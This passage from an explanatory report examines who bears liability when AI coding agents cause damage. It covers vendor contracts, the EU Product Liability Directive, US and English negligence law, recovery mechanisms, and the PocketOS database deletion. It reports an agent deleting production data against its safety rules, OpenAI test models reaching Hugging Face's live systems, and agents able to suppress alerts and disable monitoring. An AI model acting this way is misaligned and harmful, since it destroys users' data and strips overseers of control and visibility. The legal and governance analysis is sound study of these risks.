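It isn't clear that POLAR's analysis caused the improvement on the airline tasks, either. In a separate test with one model, a version that refused nearly every change raised the score by 0.087, and the full version raised it by 0.080. The researchers also had no labels showing which blocked calls were harmful, so they couldn't measure how much damage POLAR prevented.

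A harness could make better use of the classes by deciding how to handle an action instead of whether to allow it. It could let restorable changes run, log a compensating action for effects that can't be restored but can be compensated for, and ask a person only about final effects. POLAR includes a mode that asks the user for confirmation, but Kang and colleagues had no reliable results for it.

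### How restoring a snapshot can repeat a payment

Recovery can itself cause an external effect. Suppose the agent pays for the phone-checking service, crashes, and restarts from a snapshot taken before the payment. The restored agent has no record of paying, so it pays again.

Many payment services guard against duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the service recognize a repeated request. The protection fails if the repeat doesn't carry the same label. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) points out that an agent restored to an earlier state tends to write a slightly different request, which the service then treats as new. A restore can also bring back a permission the agent has already used up, such as approval for a single payment.

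The solution is to keep a record of irreversible actions outside the snapshot. When the restored agent tries to pay again, the harness can return the saved receipt without contacting the service. Similarly, after a crash, Cordon resends an action only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Otherwise, it leaves the case for review.

Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, and only 27 (6%) offered any rollback mechanism. Because they searched specifically for work on rollback and related topics, the share would probably be even lower in an ordinary sample.

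The 27 also include systems that only correct the agent's own memory or reverse part of a workflow. Ding and colleagues say that mechanisms for reversing external effects are rarer still, and that none of the works reported how often recovery from errors in stored information succeeded or what resources it required. The survey covers research on agents in general, so the 6% isn't the share of coding products with an undo feature.

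### Delayed deletion by the service

A service's operator can make some external effects reversible. When a customer deletes a database, the host can disconnect it but keep the data for a while, then erase it only if nobody has objected. Unlike Cordon's outbox, this protects the data no matter which harness or script sent the request, or whether it used a stolen token.

Railway already did this for deletions through its website, but the agent at PocketOS used a route that deleted data immediately. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes what Railway changed afterwards:

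- Deletions requested by a program now wait 48 hours, and the customer can reverse them during that time.
- Railway also delays the deletion of a volume's backups.
- The company is reviewing how it presents access tokens. The PocketOS token covered everything in the account, although Railway offered narrower ones.

Abdelwahab writes that the problem "can't happen moving forward". That claim is reasonable for the exact request the agent sent, but the delay covers only the deletion of whole resources, such as a volume or a project. It does not cover a `DROP TABLE` command inside the database.

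Forty-eight hours may also be too short. If an agent deletes a little-used database at six on a Friday evening, the data is permanently gone by six on Sunday, before anyone returns to work. The customer can get a busy database back, but the shop can't take orders until someone notices the deletion and reverses it.

Point-in-time recovery can restore a deleted table by rebuilding the database as it was at a chosen moment. Railway customers have been able to start this kind of recovery from the command line since September, according to the company's *Changelog #0306* (2026). Railway puts the recovered data in a separate database and leaves the original unchanged, so the shop could copy back the customer table as it was before the accident without losing later orders. This works only if Railway archived the database's changes for the relevant period, which the shop should check before it needs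 a recovery.

Railway designed the new commands for both agents and people. The same set of commands also manages backups and their schedules, so an agent that can use them to repair a database might also be able to weaken the database's protection. The shop would be safer if it kept at least one backup in an account the agent can't access.

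## When do vendors' contracts make the user responsible?

If the shop loses its customer table and has no usable backup, it may ask the vendor of its coding agent to pay. The vendor will point to the contract the shop accepted when it signed up. Cursor's contract, for example, has one clause for code the agent suggests and another for code the agent runs automatically.

### Who is the customer's contract with?

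SpaceX acquired Cursor in August 2026 and has renamed it Grok Build, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported the name change on November 30.

The contracting company is still Anysphere, Inc., which created Cursor. On December 4, its contract for business customers, the *Master Services Agreement*, was headed "Cursor is now Grok Build" but named Anysphere as the other party.

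In the November 12 version of Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, affiliates such as SpaceXAI LLC can rely on the limits on liability but owe the customer nothing. The contract therefore protects Anysphere's new owner, but a customer can bring a claim under it only against Anysphere.

### Suggestions and automatic execution

Anysphere's *Terms of Service* cover people whose company has no business agreement. They define "Suggestions" as the code, outputs "or other functions" that the product returns, which is probably broad enough to include a shell command. The user is responsible for evaluating suggestions and bears all the risks of using them.

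The clause on automatic execution covers any feature that runs suggested code "without manual review or confirmation". A user who enables such a feature assumes all the risks, including outages, software defects, data loss and security vulnerabilities. The user must also provide suitable safeguards, testing and monitoring.

For users under the *Terms of Service*, the second clause adds little, because they already bear all the risks of using suggestions. It mainly makes it harder for them to claim they weren't told about data loss. Business customers give up more when they turn on automatic execution, because their agreement makes them responsible for *evaluating* the risks of suggestions but has them *assume* the risks only in the clause on automatic execution.

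Neither contract distinguishes between running a command in a sandbox and running it directly. Confining an agent to a container reduces the chance of damage, but a company that lets the agent run commands automatically accepts the same risks under either contract as a user with no sandbox.

What counts as enabling the feature is open to some argument. Under Cursor's recommended default, a classifier reviews the calls that don't run in the sandbox. That isn't manual review, so the clause seems to apply. But a user who never changed the setting could argue that Anysphere enabled the feature. Anysphere also promises to label the feature clearly, so a user could argue that the clause shouldn't apply if the label was confusing.

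### What could the shop recover?

Three other kinds of clause affect how much a customer could recover. A disclaimer removes promises about quality that the law might otherwise imply. A cap limits how much one party can owe the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, usually when an outsider sues them.

| | Terms of Service | Business agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the text | September 1, 2026 | November 12, 2026 |
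| Promises about quality | None | The service will work substantially as its documentation describes, and Anysphere will make reasonable efforts to keep out malware |
| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Indirect losses, and all lost data, revenue and profits |
| Cap on Anysphere's liability | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Twelve months' fees, with exceptions such as gross negligence |
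| Anysphere's indemnity | None | Outsiders' claims that the service or a suggestion infringes their intellectual property |
| User's indemnity | Claims arising from misuse, from breaking the terms or the law, or from infringing inputs | Outsiders' claims about infringing data or about use that breaks the agreement |

If the shop's developer pays $20 a month under the *Terms of Service*, Anysphere would owe at most six months' fees, or $120, whether the agent deleted one file or the whole customer table. If a team of ten paid $40 each per month under the business agreement, the cap would be $400 after one month and $4,800 after a full year, because it counts fees already paid.

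The business agreement excludes lost data altogether, though it otherwise looks more generous. Gross negligence (roughly, extreme carelessness) removes the cap, but on a literal reading it doesn't remove the separate exclusion for lost data and revenue. The shop might still recover the cost of paying someone to repair its systems, though Anysphere could argue that this is also a form of data loss.

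The indemnity doesn't help with a deleted table either. It would apply if another company sued the shop because the agent had reproduced that company's copyrighted code, but not if the shop's customers sued over their lost addresses.

The exceptions to the cap can also hurt the customer. Under both contracts, users may not send Anysphere data with special legal or industry protection, such as health records or payment card data. Business customers who break this rule have no cap on their liability. If the shop's agent opened a file of card numbers while looking for something else, the harness would normally send the contents to the model. The shop could then be in breach, even though nobody there decided to share the file.

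Other vendors seem to allocate risk similarly. According to the newsletter Secure Agentics, Anthropic's commercial terms leave customers to decide whether an output suits their purpose and require them to indemnify Anthropic against claims arising from their use of outputs. The newsletter describes OpenAI's terms as similarly structured. However, it doesn't compare liability caps or discuss automatic execution, so it doesn't establish that a customer would recover as little from either company as from Anysphere.

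ConductAtlas' *Auto-Code Execution Risk Assumption*, a page from a service that tracks changes to contracts, counts this type of provision on 287 of the 352 platforms it follows. The page's other examples, from Netflix, Datadog and Instacart, are general use-at-your-own-risk warnings, so the count shows that companies often shift risk to users, but not how many have a clause on automatic execution.

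### Would a court enforce these terms?

A court may refuse to enforce part of a vendor's clause. Anysphere allows for this by limiting its liability only "to the fullest extent permitted by law" and noting that some places don't allow companies to disclaim implied warranties.

Consumers generally have the best chance of escaping such terms. Many countries have laws against unfair terms in consumer contracts, partly because consumers can't negotiate. Courts are usually more willing to enforce unfavorable terms against a business. The shop's developer could count as either a consumer or a business, because the *Terms of Service* cover both hobbyists and people working for companies without a business agreement.

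The cost of suing may matter more than the law. Until August 2026, Cursor's *Terms of Service* sent disputes to private arbitration. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Terms of Service* (2026) records that, from August 13, users have had to sue in one of two Texas counties, unless their own country's law prohibits this. They have one year to bring a claim under federal law and two years under state law. Class actions remain prohibited, so users with the same complaint would each have to sue separately, and few would hire a Texas lawyer to recover $120, even if they were likely to win.

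These limits bind only people who have accepted the contract. The shop's customers never agreed to Anysphere's terms, and neither did another company whose server the agent might damage, so the cap doesn't limit what they can claim from Anysphere. But if Anysphere had to pay them, it might use the indemnity to recover the money from the shop, provided the shop had misused the product or broken the terms.

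### What does clicking "allow" transfer?

A user who approves each command is still responsible under the contract, because the clause on suggestions applies even though the clause on automatic execution doesn't. Approval matters more as evidence of what the user knew, which could be important if a court sets the contract aside or an employer wants to know who made the mistake.

How much an approval proves depends on what the person could see.

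| Form of approval | What the person can check | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking "allow" on a command | The text of the command | What the program does, and which system a setting such as `$DATABASE_URL` refers to |
| Accepting a patch | Every line that will change | How the code behaves when it runs, and what its packages contain |
| Merging after a second person's review | The same lines, with a second opinion and often test results | Anything that neither the reviewers nor the tests covered |

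If a developer had clicked "allow" on the Prisma command that erased a live database, they would technically have authorized it, but the click would be weak evidence that they had accepted the risk of losing the data. It would be even weaker evidence if they had already answered dozens of harmless prompts that day.

A visible patch is better evidence. If the shop's migration contained the line `DROP TABLE customers` and the developer accepted it, they would struggle to claim that the agent hid the danger. This evidence gets weaker as the patch gets longer, because a person can't read 4,000 changed lines as carefully as four.

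Adding a second reviewer makes it more likely that someone will notice a mistake, and creates a record of who wrote, reviewed and merged the change. But both reviewers usually work for the company using the agent, so this mostly divides responsibility within that company. It doesn't shift any responsibility to the vendor, and might help the vendor, which could point out that two people had approved the change.

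Some rules make sure that a person takes responsibility for an agent's work. When GitHub launched its Copilot coding agent in 2025, it did not let the developer who gave the agent a task also provide the required approval for the result. Otherwise, a developer could have used the agent to get around a requirement that two people be involved. The rule applies only to projects that require approval.

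The Linux kernel project's guidance on AI coding assistants requires the person who submits generated code to review it, check that its license is compatible and take full responsibility for it. Each contribution needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which someone certifies that they have the right to submit it, and agents must not add this line. An "Assisted-by" line can name the tool.

A contributor who takes responsibility for a faulty driver by signing off on it may have to fix it and may lose the maintainers' trust. The contributor hasn't promised that the driver works or agreed to pay for damage such as a company's server crashes, because the sign-off line only certifies where the code came from.

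### Who accepted blame for PocketOS?

The clause on automatic execution was very probably in force when Cursor's agent deleted the PocketOS database on April 24, 2026. ConductAtlas recorded the clause six days later, and its summary of the contract gives January 13 as the effective date. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, reported that users had already borne the risks of suggestions since June 2025.

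The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, doesn't mention which contract PocketOS had or whether automatic execution was on. Both details would affect a claim against Anysphere:

- If automatic execution was on, PocketOS had assumed the risk of data loss in so many words.
- If someone approved the command, the clause on suggestions would apply instead. That person would have seen the word `volumeDelete` and an ID beginning `3d2c42fb`, but nothing to show that the volume held production data.
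- If the harness should have asked for approval and didn't, PocketOS would have its best argument, because it could blame a defect in the product and not a choice by the user.

Crane could also cite Cursor's documentation, which described "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from altering or destroying production systems. Anysphere promises in its current business agreement that the service will work substantially as documented. If PocketOS had a similar promise in April, it could claim that Anysphere broke it. Anysphere would probably reply that "can stop" doesn't mean "will always stop". Even if PocketOS won, the current agreement would exclude damages for its lost data and revenue.

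The agent's "confession" is weaker evidence than Crane suggests. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This is consistent with what happened, but the request log is better evidence, because a model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards without a reliable record of why it acted.

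| Party | Public position on blame | Position under the contracts |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and left the model's responsibility for a later post | Bears its own losses unless it can pass them on |
| Anysphere (Cursor) | Tom's Hardware had seen no statement when the data came back | Can rely on the clauses on suggestions and automatic execution, and on the cap |
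| Anthropic | Tom's Hardware had seen no statement when the data came back | Supplied the model through Cursor, so PocketOS may have had no relevant contract with it |
| Railway | Conceded that its token setup was unclear and changed its deletion policy | Depends on Railway's own contract with PocketOS |
| Car-rental businesses | No joint public position | Can look to their contracts with PocketOS, and aren't bound by Cursor's terms |

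Crane wrote that every Railway access token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, replied that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but admitted that the setup process made the broadest kind the easiest to create. A token limited to the test environment should have protected production. But the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a program can act, not what it can do there, so PocketOS couldn't have used one to restrict a program to managing domains.

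Neither Crane's post nor Railway's account mentions compensation. Crane contacted a lawyer while the data was missing. After Railway recovered it, Tom's Hardware quoted a friendlier message in which Crane proposed working together to improve Railway's tools. The recovery made a lawsuit less attractive because the remaining losses came mostly from the disruption.

Much of that damage fell on people who had never chosen to use an agent. On the Saturday after the deletion, customers arrived at car-rental businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were still paying for accounts missing from the restored database.

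### Should users carry this risk?

The vendors' case is that users control how much damage an accident can do. The customer decides which passwords to leave on the developer's machine, whether to keep a separate backup and whether the agent works near production. Anysphere can't inspect every customer's systems, and a $20 subscription can't pay for insurance on a database worth millions. Anysphere states in its terms that it wouldn't offer the service without these limits on liability.

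Priebe (2026), a lawyer at Seyfarth Shaw, largely agrees in *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*. Priebe argues that companies deploying agents must govern them with narrow credentials, human approval for destructive actions and isolated backups. An employee or contractor with the same access could have caused the same damage. Priebe also faults Railway, but wrongly describes the deletion request as unauthenticated, when it used a valid token.

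Critics reply that vendors make many of the important choices themselves, including whether the sandbox is on by default, how much an approval prompt reveals and which mode new users get. Crane objected that PocketOS had followed the industry's advice by paying for a leading model and writing explicit safety rules. Secure Agentics adds that vendors know agents are vulnerable to prompt injection but leave the customer to bear the consequences. It rejects the comparison with a hammer, whose maker isn't liable to someone who hits their own thumb, because a hammer doesn't run commands or mistake a stranger's text for instructions.

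The critics are right that the contracts don't assign responsibility according to who controls what. It makes sense for PocketOS to be responsible for a powerful token in an unrelated file, since nobody at Cursor could have known it was there. Making a user bear all the loss is much harder to justify when a vendor's approval prompt hides the target of a command, or when a setting doesn't work as documented. Anysphere's terms treat these cases almost identically, apart from the business agreement's promise about documentation and its exception for gross negligence.

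A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms. Under the business agreement, a signed order form takes precedence over the standard text, so a bank could ask the vendor to accept a higher liability cap or to take responsibility for data loss when a documented safeguard fails. The online shop, signing up with a credit card, will almost certainly get the standard terms.

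## Who is liable in law when an agent causes damage?

General law governs claims by people who never accepted a vendor's contract, and it can override parts of that contract for those who did.

Liability depends largely on who suffered the loss. From December 9, 2026, new EU rules may let a person whose family photographs were deleted by their coding agent claim against the vendor without proving that anyone was careless. A company that loses its bookings in the same way can't use those rules. In the EU, the United States and England, it will usually have to claim under a contract or prove negligence (a failure to take reasonable care).

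### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which lawyers usually call the new Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law under which they disputed whether software was a product. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) considers that dispute over because the new definition of a product includes software. The directive's full text, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles. Recital 13 confirms that AI systems and cloud software count as products.

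Liability under the Directive doesn't depend on fault, so a manufacturer can be liable even if it was careful. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

A vendor is a manufacturer if it develops an agent or, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, sells one under its own brand. A model from another company is probably a component, so the injured person could claim the full amount from either the vendor or the model developer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorized representative can also be liable.

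Under recital 18, however, a manufacturer doesn't take responsibility for an outside component merely by making it technically possible to connect one. If a user attaches a third party's MCP server, such as a database tool, and it causes the damage, the agent's vendor could cite this recital to deny responsibility.

The Directive exempts free and open-source software only when someone develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds a volunteer's code into a paid agent is liable for defects in that code.

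The online shop can be a manufacturer too. If it releases a phone app that wipes a customer's photographs, the customer can claim from the shop, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Januschewsky, who builds software with Claude Code, treats tools used only inside the business as outside the new rules. That may be too optimistic, because the definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use.

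### Which products and countries do the new rules cover?

The Directive covers products that first reach the EU market, or first go into commercial use there, after December 8, 2026. The original text gave the date as December 9, and the EU corrected it in May. The 1985 law still applies to older products.

Most of today's coding agents are already on the market, but their vendors update them constantly. Recital 40 treats a product as newly supplied when an update substantially modifies it. Unless product safety rules set another test, an update is substantial if it meets two conditions:

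- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

An update that lets a suggestion-only tool run commands by itself might qualify, while a bug fix wouldn't. A new model in an existing harness is harder to classify, and vendors and claimants will probably disagree about it.

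Member states must also pass national laws to put the Directive into effect, and many are late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany has since passed its law, and Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that it will let consumers claim for lost data. Austria had only a ministry's draft as of December 4, according to Januschewsky. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules.

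A private person generally can't enforce a directive against a company until national law implements it. An Austrian hobbyist may therefore have to rely on the old rules until then, although courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

### A hobbyist's photographs and a company's bookings

The Directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons (people, not companies). Article 6 limits that damage to death or injury, harm to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property that the owner uses only for work. The exclusion is wider for data, because recital 22 rules out a claim even if the data is used only partly for work.

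| Loss | Claim under the Directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist's family photographs | Possibly | A private person has lost private data |
| The same photographs, with a free copy online | Probably not | Getting the data back costs nothing |
| A freelancer's archive of work and family photographs | No, at least for files used in the work | Partly professional use is enough to exclude data |
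| A car-rental company's bookings | No | The claimant is a company and the data is professional |
| A traveler's extra costs after the company lost the booking | No | The loss is purely financial |
| A private password that the agent leaked | No | The Directive leaves data leaks to other laws |

The law covers equipment more broadly than data. If a defective agent somehow ruined a laptop that the freelancer used for both work and private life, the freelancer could claim for the laptop but not for the work files on it.

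Even the hobbyist might recover little. The Directive covers the cost of restoring the files, such as a data-recovery firm's bill. If nobody can restore them, the financial loss may be small even when the files mattered a great deal to their owner. Compensation for distress depends on national law. But the new rules drop the old €500 deduction for property damage, which makes small claims more worthwhile.

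The Directive also does not cover money that an agent spends or loses. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their bank login would bear any resulting losses.

### What makes an agent defective?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and several of the recitals bear directly on coding agents:

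- **Warnings.** A manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by listing everything that might go wrong. A contract clause warning users about data loss therefore wouldn't be enough.
- **Inattention.** Foreseeable use includes some careless use, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A claimant could argue that vendors should expect users to approve prompts without reading them, since Anthropic found that its users approved about 93%.
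- **Unexpected behavior.** A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm this causes.
- **Protective products.** If a product exists to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm does, its failure to do so counts against it. The same reasoning could apply to a sandbox or a delete-protection feature.

A product isn't defective just because a better one exists, so a claimant couldn't win only by showing that YoloFS would have staged the deletion.

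The rules on evidence help people who can't inspect the vendor's systems. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. If the vendor doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. An agent that deletes photographs when asked to rename them might qualify.

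In technically difficult cases, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Under Recital 48, claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works internally. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

Article 11 gives manufacturers several defenses. One is that the defect arose after the product reached the market, but this fails if the cause is software that the manufacturer still controls, including its updates. Another is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A vendor would struggle to argue this about prompt injection, which has been public knowledge for years. Finland will continue to exclude this second defense, according to Reed Smith.

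The injured person's own fault can reduce or remove the compensation. If the hobbyist approved a command that plainly named the photograph folder, the vendor would have a good argument for this. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the vendor's liability, so if a defective agent followed hidden instructions in a web page, its vendor couldn't deduct the attacker's share.

Contracts can't limit claims under the Directive. For users with a valid claim, a cap like Anysphere's would therefore have no effect.

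### Could a patch and a command have different legal status?

Under Recital 13, information isn't a product, and "the mere source code of software" counts as information. A patch is source code, so a vendor might be liable for a command its agent ran but not for identical code the agent only proposed.

Suppose a hobbyist asks an agent for a script to sort photographs, and the script deletes them. If the agent returned the script as a patch and the hobbyist ran it, the vendor could argue that it had supplied only information. It could cite a 2021 judgment under the old law, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong health advice in a newspaper didn't make the newspaper a defective product. That argument is weaker if the harness ran the script, because the vendor's software deleted the photographs.

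Even in the first case, the hobbyist could reasonably argue that the defective product is the agent rather than the patch, because the agent produced dangerous code in response to a harmless request. Recital 13 excludes the code as a product, but it doesn't clearly exclude the program that wrote it. The agent also differs from a newspaper because it writes instructions to order for the user's own computer.

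The question is unsettled because no court has applied the Directive yet, and recitals can't override its articles. A claim over a command the agent executed looks more likely to succeed than one over a patch, partly because the person who reviewed and ran the patch may share the blame. Many sessions fall between the two, such as when a harness applies a patch automatically but the user runs the program the next day.

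### Negligence in the United States

American law has no general equivalent of the Directive for AI. A person who sues for negligence must normally prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused harm of a kind the law compensates.

In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability, meaning liability without fault, on AI makers if they consider AI socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Carelessness is harder to show while norms for safe practice are still developing, but Calo expects negligence law to push companies toward better controls, as it has in computer security.

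Anat Lior, another law professor, is more optimistic about proving fault. "Courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability," Lior told Axios. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the event itself. By the same reasoning, a court might not need to know why a model sent a deletion request if the harness's maker had promised that it would block such requests. Lior thinks that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying a model may share it when their choices contribute to the harm.

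Axios also quotes Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm sues AI companies. He believes existing product-liability and consumer-protection law can address much of the problem. Clarkson stands to benefit if that view prevails, but Calo's view is also only a prediction.

Many claims over deleted databases could fail because of the kind of harm involved. In negligence cases, American courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses, and they disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. A negligence claim by a car-rental customer who lost a booking might therefore fail even if the company was careless.

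Under California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to the shop as well as to the vendor and the model developer.

AB 316 doesn't make any of them automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or point to someone else's fault. Anysphere, for instance, couldn't argue in its defense that the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that the shop had left a production password where the agent could find it.

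### How much care is reasonable?

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the loss it could prevent. A defendant is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the accident without it, and $L$ is the size of the loss. Most precautions reduce a risk without eliminating it, so the useful comparison is with the reduction.

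Suppose the shop could give its agent a login that works only on a test copy of the database. Setting this up and maintaining it would cost $600 a year. It would reduce the yearly chance that the agent wipes the customer table from 1% to 0.1%, and a wipe would cause $200,000 of harm. The expected saving is

$$(0.01 - 0.001) \times \$200{,}000 = \$1{,}800$$

The saving is three times the cost, so a court using this test would probably expect the shop to take the precaution. Suppose the shop could also pay someone $30,000 a year to watch every session, which would reduce the remaining risk from 0.1% to 0.02%. That would save only $160 a year on average, so the shop could reasonably decline.

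These figures are invented, and the sides in a real dispute wouldn't agree on them. Public incident reports don't give accident rates, so each side's experts would argue for their own estimate of $P$. Juries usually consider what a reasonable person would have done, without calculating anything. The formula also covers only carelessness, so an injured customer would still have to prove the rest of the claim.

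### English law

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on how the law of England and Wales applies to harm caused by AI. Such statements can influence courts but don't bind them. According to *AI liability enters the real world*, a summary by the law firm Penningtons, the taskforce concluded that an AI system has no legal personality, so liability must fall on a person or a company.

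The group thinks existing law can handle most disputes. Contracts will usually allocate the risk between the companies in a supply chain, and negligence will often decide who is liable where no contract does. Penningtons expects judges to give little weight to the excuse "the AI did it" and to focus on duty, foreseeability, causation and reasonable care. The practical result is much the same as under AB 316, without a special statute.

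Professionals owe a duty of skill and care when they use AI, so a software contractor who let an agent run a migration on a client's database without first reading the migration could be liable to the client. The group also says that a professional might, in some circumstances, be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it.

English courts, like American ones, are reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial losses, so the shop's customers would probably do better to rely on their contracts with it.

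### Does a sandbox change who is liable?

None of these laws exempts a company because it put its agent in a sandbox. If the agent damages a stranger's server through an approved network connection, the company can still be liable. The sandbox can affect the outcome, though, because it is evidence of how much care the parties took.

Turning on a sandbox helps the shop show reasonable care. Excluding the migration script from the sandbox could count against the shop, especially if the agent had been free to edit the script. The shop's lawyer would have to explain why a test database wasn't a practical alternative.

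A vendor's liability depends largely on whether its agent runs in a sandbox by default. A plaintiff could argue that other vendors could turn their sandboxes on by default, as Codex and Cursor do. A vendor might answer that sandboxes block legitimate work and that users would turn them off anyway. The incident reports support both arguments, so there would be a real dispute over whether the benefits of a default sandbox outweigh its drawbacks.

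A sandbox can also increase a vendor's risk of liability if it works less well than users have reason to expect. Suppose a vendor advertises protection against outside connections, but the sandbox fails to start and the harness runs the command anyway. The user may have taken fewer precautions because of the advertising. Under the Directive, a claimant could compare the failed sandbox to a smoke alarm that doesn't sound.

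Likewise, an agent's belief that a live system was simulated is unlikely to excuse the company that deployed the agent. The owner of the live system never agreed to take part in a test. If the company's prompt described the system as a simulation, the prompt would be evidence of the company's mistake.

### Logs and snapshots as evidence

To decide who was at fault, a court has to establish what happened. Different records answer different parts of that question.

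| Record | What it can show | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's log | The tool call, its time and any approval | What a program did after it started |
| The network proxy's log | Which services a command contacted | The contents of encrypted requests |
| The cloud host's log | Which credential made a request and what it deleted | Whether a person or an agent used the credential |
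| A snapshot from before the accident | Which files existed, and so what the owner lost | Who deleted them, and any effects outside the machine |

The shop would need several of these records together. The host's log might show that someone used the production password at 3:04, and the harness's log might show that the agent ran the migration tool a second earlier. A snapshot of the migration script from that moment would show whether the developer had approved a command that plainly dropped the customer table.

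Records can be deleted long before a case begins. Claude Code normally keeps its file snapshots for only about 30 days, but the Directive gives an injured person three years to bring a claim, counted from when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and who was liable. A company should save the relevant records straight after an accident. It should also keep its logs where the agent can't edit them, because logs the agent could have edited are weaker evidence.

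If a law requires a product to record its operation and the product can't do so, recital 46 lets the court presume that the product is defective. Either side can ask the court for the other's records, and the claimant's records might show that the claimant had turned off the vendor's sandbox or ignored a warning.

### Official guidance and insurance

Courts can use official security guidance to help decide which risks a company should have foreseen. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, and advised them to limit what a manipulated system can do. Narrow credentials and sandboxes are ways to do this. After such a warning, a vendor or a business using an agent would find it hard to argue that an injection attack was unforeseeable.

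Voluntary guidance isn't law, so ignoring it doesn't prove negligence by itself, and following it doesn't guarantee a successful defense. Under the Directive, breaching a mandatory safety requirement can create a presumption of defect, but departing from voluntary guidance doesn't.

Insurance determines whether a liable company has to pay from its own funds. Standard general liability policies in the United States don't treat electronic data as tangible property, so they may not cover a deleted database. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, drafted by Verisk, which supplies policy wording to the industry. These exclusions are optional, so a business has to check its own policy.

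Reed Smith advises companies to review their product liability, cyber, and technology errors and omissions insurance (the last covers mistakes in technical products and services) in light of the new EU rules. A cyber policy, for example, may cover only attacks or unauthorized access, and an insurer could argue that an agent using the shop's own valid login was neither.

### Legal action after the Hugging Face incident

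In July 2026, models in an OpenAI test environment reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. American authorities have since taken several steps:

- Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve evidence, as Mack (2026), in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, reported on August 3.
- Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, a legal demand for information, to find out whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight had violated state consumer-protection law, according to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.
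- Delaware's Department of Justice served its own subpoena, Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported on November 2.
- California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports Bonta's allegations that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The complaint calls this a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the public, such as polluting a river. It also cites OpenAI's report that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

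OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and its stronger safeguards.

Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the conduct. Neither remedy would compensate Hugging Face. The case may therefore show how far a state can use existing law to regulate AI testing, but not who must compensate a company whose systems an agent has entered.

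As a company, Hugging Face couldn't claim under the new EU Directive either. Even a private person might have no claim for harm caused during a test, because a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it hadn't put the product on the market or into service.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October 2026 for new liability rules to fill this gap. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted the new rules to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook, although parts of it aren't yet in force.

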